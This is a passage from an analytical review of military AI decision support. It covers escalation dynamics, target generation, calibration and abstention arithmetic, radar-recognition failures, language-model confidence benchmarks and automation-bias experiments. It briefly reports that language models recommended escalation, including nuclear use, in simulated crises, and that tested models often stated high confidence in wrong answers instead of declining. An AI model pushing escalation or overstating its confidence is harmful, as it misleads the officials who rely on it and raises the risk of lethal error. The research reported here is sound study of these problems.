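Machines could plausibly make such moments easier to defuse. Johnson suggests that when a threat's outcome depends on something outside either side's control, it is less a test of will, so a government loses less standing by stepping back. By the same logic, a state whose ship has been hit might accept "the software was wrong" as a reason not to retaliate. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose related work includes *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), participants were more willing to retaliate after a fatal accident with an AI-enabled weapon than after one involving only a human operator. But the participants did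 not risk an actual war, and real leaders might welcome an excuse not to retaliate. Further evidence could come from how victims responded to accidents that a government promptly blamed on software, with data to support the claim.

An agreement made before the crisis might make that excuse more believable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China might share an interest in dialogue, common norms and possibly agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. The two governments held preliminary talks on AI in May 2024, and The Straits Times has reported a proposal by American and Chinese security experts for nuclear-style safeguards. Such an agreement would not prove what happened in a particular incident, but a government that had already promised to keep people in charge of its warning systems could at least point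 to its procedures.

### Planning tools and chains of reaction

Leaders under stress consider few options and tend to stay with the first one proposed. A planning tool could add others, such as a warning, a delay or a partial withdrawal, and estimate how the opponent would react to each. Leaders who saw that a strike would probably bring retaliation might choose something milder. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists wargaming and the generation of plausible strategies among the uses of current AI models. Chivvis and Kavanagh also see value in a system that looks for weaknesses in the preferred plan and for major alternatives that have been overlooked.

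Forecasting is harder for these tools than generating options, because there have been few crises between nuclear powers and each side tries to hide its intentions. In some simulated crises, language models have recommended escalation, including nuclear use. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to own the best systems, which in Washington could give the Defense Department still more influence over the State Department. A tool that ranks options by military effect will put less forceful ones last, and a tired official may overlook them.

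The opposing argument is that two such systems facing each other can worsen a crisis. One side's software detects a gathering of drones and recommends moving a jammer forward. The other side's software classifies the jammer as preparation for an attack and recommends dispersing missile launchers, which the first side's software then detects. Each recommendation is sensible given the available data, and a commander might approve either one. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on nuclear bargaining Johnson builds on, called the underlying motive the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

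Whether an exchange escalates depends on the size of each response relative to the last. If each step is 0.8 times as large as the one before it, the steps die away, and together they add up to five times the first. If each step is 1.2 times as large, the tenth response is about six times the size of the opening move. Faster software is harmless when responses are shrinking, because the exchange only ends sooner. It is dangerous mainly when they are already growing, because ten responses that once took staffs an hour each might take ten minutes in all, and leaders would have little chance to notice the pattern and stop it.

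Defenders of decision support can correctly answer that a person approves every step and can stop the sequence, but each approver usually sees only one modest recommendation, not the ten before it. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if the display showed the whole exchange, with an estimate of how it looks to the other side. A proper test of the argument would run both countries' systems against each other. Neither country will allow that, so each has to build a substitute for its rival's software. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* cautions that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

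### Groupthink around a machine's answer

Groupthink occurs when a group settles on one view because its members keep their doubts to themselves. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials who think too highly of an AI system will converge on its answer. One of their experts compared having such a system at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict it, especially with little time left. Johnson suggests that people defer to machines because they take the output for hard science, know that the calculation is beyond them, or fear being outsmarted.

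Deferring to a machine can do harm even when the machine is more accurate than any individual adviser. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time about whether an opponent is preparing to attack, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a machine that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%. Real advisers read the same briefings and make some of the same errors, so their own vote would be right less than 84% of the time. The bigger harm is that the president may treat the five matching answers as independent, an error called correlation neglect, and count one opinion as five.

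Chivvis and Kavanagh also argue the opposite, that the same system could challenge the group's assumptions and keep it from fixating on whatever it heard first or last. This seems plausible, since a junior officer can bring a general an objection the system generated without having to present it as their own.

 Which effect wins probably depends on whether advisers write down their own view before they see the machine's.

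Some evidence suggests that the fear of deference is exaggerated. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports an experiment on approving strikes in which he and his colleagues found no automation bias. But approving a strike differs from arguing in a council, where rank and the wish to agree also matter. A better test would give many groups the same crisis and the same wrong recommendation, have half the groups record their views beforehand, and count how many members object and how often the group changes course.

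### Losing a vehicle with nobody aboard

Larry Lewis's case for tactical patience, in which a force lets an uncrewed vehicle move closer before anyone fires, extends to a crisis. The vehicle's operators have less reason to shoot first, and if they lose it, their government has no deaths to avenge. This reasoning holds if no crewed ship depends on the vehicle for protection, if the vehicle is not so valuable or secret that losing it would be a serious blow, and if its owners take no more risks with it than they would with a crewed one.

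Many writers doubt the last condition. A commentary in The American Conservative argues that leaders can easily conclude that war requires little sacrifice when people no longer do the fighting. IE University's *When AI Goes to War* says that cheap drones in Ukraine are changing the perceived cost of force in ways that could make escalation easier. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that new weapons have always encouraged illusions of control over the violence of war, and that rivals with equal technology and their survival at stake will escalate until the fighting again requires large numbers of people.

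Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose a navy sends ten crewed patrols a month into disputed waters, and each has a 2% chance of starting an exchange of fire. It can expect one exchange every five months. Uncrewed patrols might carry only a 0.5% chance each, but if the navy sends fifty a month, it can expect an exchange every four months. The opponent's behaviour may change too, since shooting down a drone is a smaller step than killing a pilot. A study that looked only at how governments respond to each lost drone would miss the effect of sending more missions.

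### More targets within the law

The arguments so far concern mistakes and misunderstandings. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, worry about a war in which every identification is correct and every strike is lawful.

In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky begin with the law of war, which forbids some attacks and permits others but generally does not oblige anyone to attack. They call the most harm the law allows the ceiling and the harm that armed forces actually do the floor. The two differ partly because soldiers feel compassion, governments want to make peace easier later, and forces often lack the means to find and strike everything they lawfully could. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this gap essential to making war more humane.

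*Programmed to Obey* (2025) discusses autonomous weapons at length. It argues that programming a weapon to attack every lawful target it identifies would turn a legal permission to attack into an instruction to attack. According to the paper, this argument generally does not apply to decision support, because an operator can still decline a recommendation.

"Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", by Shany and Shereshevsky in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that decision support can expand a war by removing the shortage of targets that once limited it. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Operators can still reject targets, but where hostility is deep and few people feel much reluctance,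 practice moves towards the legal limit. In a crisis, the same mechanism could turn a limited exchange into a wide one, because a force with a full target list doesn't have to pause to find more, and diplomats lose the opening that a pause would give them. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, also expects decision support to alter calculations about violence and so shift the thresholds of warfare.

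Defenders of these systems point out that commanders remain accountable for what they strike and do not have to strike every target on a long list. A long list might even protect civilians, because a commander with 50 options can choose the one with no civilians nearby. Limited supplies of bombs and aircraft also restrict how many targets can be struck. These are good points, but they depend on commanders choosing selectively from the list. If commanders measure success by the number of targets struck, a longer list means more destruction.

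Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of his work is theoretical. He leaves open whether states locked in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would go on striking as much as their human analysts could manage. Comparing similar campaigns with and without the software would help, provided that researchers counted the targets commanders declined as well as those they attacked. The share of targets attacked could mislead on its own, because a force that attacks 60% of 100 targets and later 60% of 18,000 has declined the same proportion but done 180 times as much damage.

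Shereshevsky and Shany have considered several remedies. One is to presume a strike unlawful if decision support contributed to it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that such rules have a serious drawback, because they could reward a defender for hiding more of its forces among civilians.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

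Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, question the common claim that AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely. Drawing on economics, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, and judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the formula for the engagement threshold, a machine can supply p but not the costs C_a and C_m, which depend on political and moral values.

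Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so armies will make more of them, and somebody will have to decide how to respond to each one. If a commander can specify the response in advance, one decision covers thousands of cases and senior commanders gain power. If the right response depends on local circumstances, junior people on the spot will have to decide, and they will need to understand both the politics and the software.

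How well automation works then depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Most crises lack both good data and clear judgment. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article by Goldfarb and Lindsay, stresses that both may also be missing in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives an institutional explanation, which is that commercial AI succeeds in orderly conditions that war may not provide.

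Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to become slower and less decisive when forces rely on human judgment to use machine predictions. More people would have a say in each decision, which would lead to more second-guessing. An enemy facing good predictions would also try to change the problem by poisoning data, spreading disinformation or presenting targets that are morally hard to strike. This would turn the force's reliance on human judgment into a weakness. A slower war could still be dangerous, because months of controversy and ambiguous incidents give two nuclear powers many chances to misread each other.

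The argument is weak because judgment may become more valuable without anyone providing more of it, and an officer with 3.6 seconds per target can provide almost none. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before chatbots could draft a plan and a justification for it. Such a system can propose values for C_a and C_m as fluently as it estimates p. A hurried staff might accept those values as if they were predictions, without noticing that it had made a moral choice for which somebody is still responsible.

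Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast can at least be tested. If they are right, forces that adopt decision support will need larger headquarters, better-educated junior officers and more discussion of each important decision. If those forces instead cut staff and approve more strikes per person, the fears about speed will look better founded. Goldfarb and Lindsay also ask whether China's PLA has the technical skill, flexible organisation and operational experience to make its AI work in wartime. The PLA's staffing and exercises would be better evidence of this than the number of systems it buys.

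## Tests of how well machines know what they do not know

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, but a crew can compare that score with an engagement threshold only if it is calibrated. Let C be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let Z be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as

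Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C.

Nine in ten labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right, as are seven in ten with a confidence of 0.7, and so on at every level.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier labels 100 contacts as drones, airliners, fighters and so on, and somebody later establishes what each one was.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points too high |
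| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots the share of labels that are correct against the classifier's stated confidence. Points for perfectly calibrated labels lie on the diagonal, and points for overconfident labels lie below it. This classifier has two points below the diagonal and one above it.

The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of labels in each group:

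0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The result depends on how the tester groups the labels. If the tester merges the bottom two rows, their 40 labels have an average confidence of 60%, and 24 of them, or 60%, are right. The gap disappears and the error falls to 0.03, although the classifier has not changed.

For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A right label at 95% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.95², or about 0.9. The 100 labels in the table average 0.15. A system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability.

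A classifier can also have a low calibration error and still give useless scores. Because 78 of the 100 labels are right, a classifier that attached "78%" to each would have a calibration error of zero, but a crew could not use its scores to decide which labels to check. Its Brier score would be 0.17, slightly worse than 0.15. A buyer who asked only for a low calibration error might choose this classifier.

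### Ways to estimate uncertainty

The method that takes the least work is to rescale the scores. A typical classifier computes a raw number for each label and converts them into percentages that add up to 100. The top percentage is often too high, so engineers correct it using labelled examples that they kept out of training. In the most common version, they divide all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen to make the percentages best fit those examples. With raw numbers of 4, 2 and 0, the top label gets 87%, and dividing them by 2 lowers this to 67%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

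Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their answers. If every copy gives a contact a 50% chance of being a drone, the image is probably ambiguous and a better sensor might help. If half the copies give 95% and the other half 5%, they have learned different rules, and more training data might help. *ELC* (2026), a study of radar pulses, uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric for noise in the data and epistemic for gaps in what a model has learned. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) found that uncertainty about an object's direction stayed between about 4 and 10 degrees on familiar data but reached 80 degrees on unfamiliar data.

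Copies of a network that perform similarly in one test can differ greatly in another. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, a group that includes US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles. The copies' accuracy ranged from 70% to 87% on real images taken from similar angles, and from 11% to 96% on real images taken from a steeper angle. The second test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, but a force that had bought a single copy would have had no warning of whether that copy would do well or badly at the steeper angle. Comparing copies would not reveal a mistake that all of them learned from the same data.

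Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled examples from outside the training data and want the set to contain the right label 90% of the time. They rank the examples from highest to lowest by the confidence the classifier gave to each one's true label. They then take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the true label of that example got 15%, the system lists every label that scores at least 15% on a new contact. A contact with 50% for bomber, 40% for airliner and 10% for helicopter gets the answer "bomber or airliner". *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses a different method but recommends the same answer for these two aircraft until more evidence arrives.

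The guarantee is easy to misread because it is an average over all contacts. Suppose a system has a 90% hit rate, its only labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", and it gives both labels to half the contacts. Those answers always include the right label, so all the misses fall on the other half, and the system is wrong about 20% of the contacts it gives a single label. The hit rate can also be much lower for one kind of contact. If airliners make up 5% of the traffic, the system could leave out the right label for every airliner and still have a hit rate of 95%.

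Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data. The simplest check treats an input as suspect when the network's highest class score is low. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) tested this with a network trained on five military vehicles and then shown images of ten. The scores for familiar and unfamiliar vehicles overlapped too much to tell them apart reliably.

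Rainey and colleagues tested a more direct check. Before it chooses a label, their network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The detector measures the distance from this list to the nearest one from the reference images and flags the image if the distance is over a limit that only about 1% of familiar images should exceed. It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise, but it was much worse at predicting mistakes. For one copy of the network, it flagged 96% of the images from the steeper angle, yet the copy labelled 80% of the flagged images correctly. For another, it flagged 88%, and the copy labelled only 25% of those correctly. This second copy also mislabelled 24% of the unflagged real images from the familiar angles, so unflagged images need checking too.

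### The price of abstaining

Abstention occurs when a system declines to give a recommendation and passes the case to a person or asks for more data. Let L be the cost of a wrong label and R the cost of a referral, which covers the analyst's time, the delay and the analyst's own mistakes. If the confidence c is calibrated, giving the label has an expected cost of (1 − c) × L. The system should therefore abstain when

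c < 1 − R/L.

If one wrong label is as bad as four referrals, the system should abstain below 75%. Applied to the 100 contacts in the table, with a wrong label costing one unit, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Wrong labels | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Abstain when stated confidence is below 75% | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Abstain when the true share right is below 75% | 6 | 40 | 16 |
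| Always abstain | 0 | 100 | 25 |

The classifier assigns 80% confidence to a group of labels that are right only 70% of the time, so it labels cases it should have referred. This adds one unit of loss here. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns more generally that a poorly calibrated system may abstain needlessly or fail to abstain when the risk is high.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the trade-off with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases that a system answers. This classifier's error rate is 22% if it labels every contact, 15% if it labels 80 and 10% if it labels 60. The right point on the curve depends on R, which can change within minutes. When a missile is close and no analyst is free, a referral may be as harmful as a mistake, and under the rule the system then has no reason to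 abstain, however poor its information.

### Target recognition in new conditions

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90%, and he blamed the training data. These figures are an officer's rough summary of a 2021 experimental program, so they don't show how accurate current systems are.

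Newer and much better documented tests show that the underlying problem remains. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground by day or night and through cloud. One network, trained on 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images from the same scenes, but only 22.8% of those in factory, city and woodland scenes.

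Much of the high score came from the background in the images. When Shaya removed the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone, it still identified the missing vehicle in 75.6% of images from the training scenes, but in only 6.9% of images from new scenes, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Showing a network only the vehicles raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been reducing accuracy there. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

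Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle, as in Simpson's example. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya then imitated a reference library with gaps. Thirty vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and ten had none within 45 degrees of it. The network correctly identified the ten missing types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when *no* type had images at the test angle. It labeled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the other thirty. Filling most of the library had made the network worse at identifying the vehicles still missing from it, and in a military library those are likely to be the ones that an enemy hides best. The network correctly identified the other thirty types 69% of the time, so a user could easily have thought that it worked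 well at that angle.

Shaya describes these mistakes as confident, although the experiments measured only which label the network chose, not how high that label scored. The proposed remedy uses the angle of each image, which the system has, instead of confidence scores. The system can calculate the distance to the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst when that distance is large.

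Public research on radar recognition has measured accuracy far more often than calibration. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists uncertainty estimation as future work, and *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a new radar-image model, acknowledges that its twelve benchmarks address calibration only indirectly. Armed forces may have better, unpublished figures.

### Why the guarantees fail

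Rescaling and conformal prediction both assume that new contacts resemble the labelled examples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) cautions that violations of this assumption are very common, and that the sets may then miss their promised hit rate. For example, if haze lowers the scores of true labels, the 15% cut-off set in clear weather will exclude too many of those labels.

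A change in the mix of contacts can do the same damage even when every image looks familiar. If a score of 95% is calibrated in a test where half the contacts are hostile, the same image implies only a 16% probability that the contact is hostile at the 1% base rate of the earlier example. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this effect by resampling a set of medical images to change the mix of diagnoses. Conformal prediction's guarantee held on the original mix but failed on the new one.

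Engineers have partial remedies. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new conditions. This works if the weights are right and if similar images still show the same kinds of object as before. An enemy who puts out inflatable tanks breaks the second requirement. When conditions drift slowly, engineers can give more weight to recent examples, but the guarantee weakens as the drift grows. They can also collect new examples in each new setting, although in a war somebody has to find out what each contact was.

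A set of labels may have to be large to include the right one reliably, as a test on satellite images shows. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used images from five regions of the world, with 62 possible labels and a target of including the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it 88.6% of the time overall, but Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The median set had about seven labels, which might help an analyst search a large area, but an officer could hardly use it to approve a strike.

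### Language models' stated confidence

Language models can give a probability along with each answer, and testers have compared these probabilities with how often the answers were correct. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In August 2025, the leading model answered 25.3% of them correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the same score for GPT-5. The other models' calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they usually are, because its makers chose questions that earlier models had failed.

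Results from 2026 are better but uneven. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Guessing among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 performed second best on the proofs but had a calibration error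 of 0.27.

The test closest to staff work comes from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented financial documents. In the harder condition the folder also contained irrelevant files. Two of the models produced these results in that condition:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
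|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0–59% | 6 | 42.5% | 17% |
| Fable 5 | 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81% |

With these groups, the expected calibration error is about 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol also put 118 of its 123 answers in the top group, so its scores are of little use for choosing which answers to check.

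Sánchez's grading program sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their wording, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. Under the original grading, the six models stated a confidence of 80% or more in 72% of the answers marked wrong. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional one.

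None of the six models declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most tests reward guessing in this way. Its benchmark adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the updated version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and left about 9% without a full answer. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Carbon.

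Under that scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost 19 points, the break-even chance would be 95%, and Fable 5.2's answers would score far below zero. A model that knew about the heavier penalty would presumably decline more often. A military buyer would need to test whether it does, using a penalty based on the harm a wrong answer would do in its own operations.

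These tests used general knowledge, puzzles and financial documents. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that such results show little about a model inside a targeting process, where data, displays, commanders and time pressure also affect the outcome. Only experiments on people can show how operators respond to a confidence score. Testing is harder still for products that do many different tasks. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends orders to uncrewed vehicles. Good calibration on one of these tasks is no evidence of good calibration on another, and users are likely to try tasks that nobody has tested.

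### Forecasts and plans

An identification has a right answer that someone can check, at least in principle. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College points out that plans and forecasts often have no such answer. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

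Forecasts of specific events are easier to score than plans, but acting on a forecast can change the result. Software might give a 90% chance of an attack, leading the commander to move forces forward. If no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the move may have deterred the enemy. Forecasting systems also have few past cases to learn from. Probasco and colleagues note that uprisings number in the hundreds at most, while weather forecasters have vastly more examples and can still forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Small samples also make calibration hard to test. A system that states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right.

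More data cannot remove all uncertainty about what people will do, so Probasco and colleagues suggest changing how systems word their predictions. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than give a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording is better because it prompts the commander to ask how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the present one.

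Testers can still score part of a plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes a US Air Force exercise in which software produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. A tester can count failures such as sending an aircraft beyond its range, which is a puzzle, but cannot score whether the strike would end a crisis or widen it, which is a mystery. Pfaff proposes judging the whole staff, people and machines together, by how well it notices and corrects errors in its understanding of the situation. This seems sensible, but it doesn't give a commander a number to compare with a threshold.

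### A correct reading of a wrong record

All these measures compare an output with an answer that the tester treats as true. If the record behind that answer is false or out of date, a system can score as accurate and well calibrated and still be wrong about what is actually there. Suppose software matches a building in a photograph to an entry in a target database and is right 99% of the time, but one entry in ten lists a building that is no longer a military site. The display would show 99%, but if the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the building is both correctly matched and still a military site is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

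The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that the targeting process in the American campaign against Iran missed a note identifying one target as a school. A better image classifier would not have found the note. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. A public map can be out of date too, but it is less likely to contain the same mistake as the military database.

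## Experiments and surveys on whether people follow machine advice

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person overrules the machine when it is wrong and accepts its advice when it is right. Researchers can test this by controlling how accurate the advice is and recording who changes their answer. Their results appear to conflict. In one pair of experiments, most people changed their minds about whom to kill when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another pair, military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the recommendation came from a machine. In a separate study, labels that imitated a machine's output made no measurable difference.

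### Changing an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with some of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

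Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If half the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies, it contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant was. Participants therefore followed the advice in at most 46% of disagreements. They changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. They also changed them more often after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested AI, but the AI had more influence when the advisers were still in testing.

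Horowitz and Kahn focused on how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

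The top of this curve is based on few people. Half the participants scored below 0.20 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

More seriously, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. If someone is close to guessing, random advice that contradicts them is almost as likely to correct an error as to cause one. So the curve shows who is willing to change their mind, not who has automation bias.

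### Cadets, civilians and two ways of counting

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. A regression in the paper gives 8.3% and 18.2%.

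The two pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators. The first pair is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The regression counts only the trials with wrong advice, which were about half of the total:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
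| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Changed to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |

The regression also adjusts for differences between the groups, so its figures do not exactly match the last row. The 8% and 18% figures are better for judging how often wrong advice misleads people.

For right advice, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that the two groups hardly differ. These percentages are also shares of all trials. As shares of the trials with right advice, they come to about 89% and 90%, and it is hard to believe that people refuse a correction nine times in ten.

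This is probably because the count includes cadets who had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing an answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would have no reason to change it, and so would apparently be counted as rejecting correct advice. The paper describes its count as covering only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which gives 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table.

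The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and civilians in 52%. Suppose each group's first answers in the easier timed rounds were right as often as in practice. Cadets would then have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with right advice, and they corrected 29 of them, or about half. Civilians would have started wrong in about 382 and corrected 78, or about a fifth. On this estimate, cadets were better at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. However, the timed rounds were harder than practice, and if cadets were only guessing in those rounds, the difference in accepting right advice nearly disappears. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

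### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better at judging when to rely on advice. Their comparison cannot establish this, partly because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, and many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI, and that the average person is still a beginner with it. The first point shows that the task did not become easier, but people may still have been warier of machine advice in 2025 than in 2022. A civilian sample from 2025 would have removed this doubt.

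The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often simply because they were better at recognising aircraft, as their practice scores suggest. Someone who is right 77% of the time has much better reason to resist contradiction than someone who is right 52% of the time. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, the regression still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the civilians'. This is evidence that skill was not the whole explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

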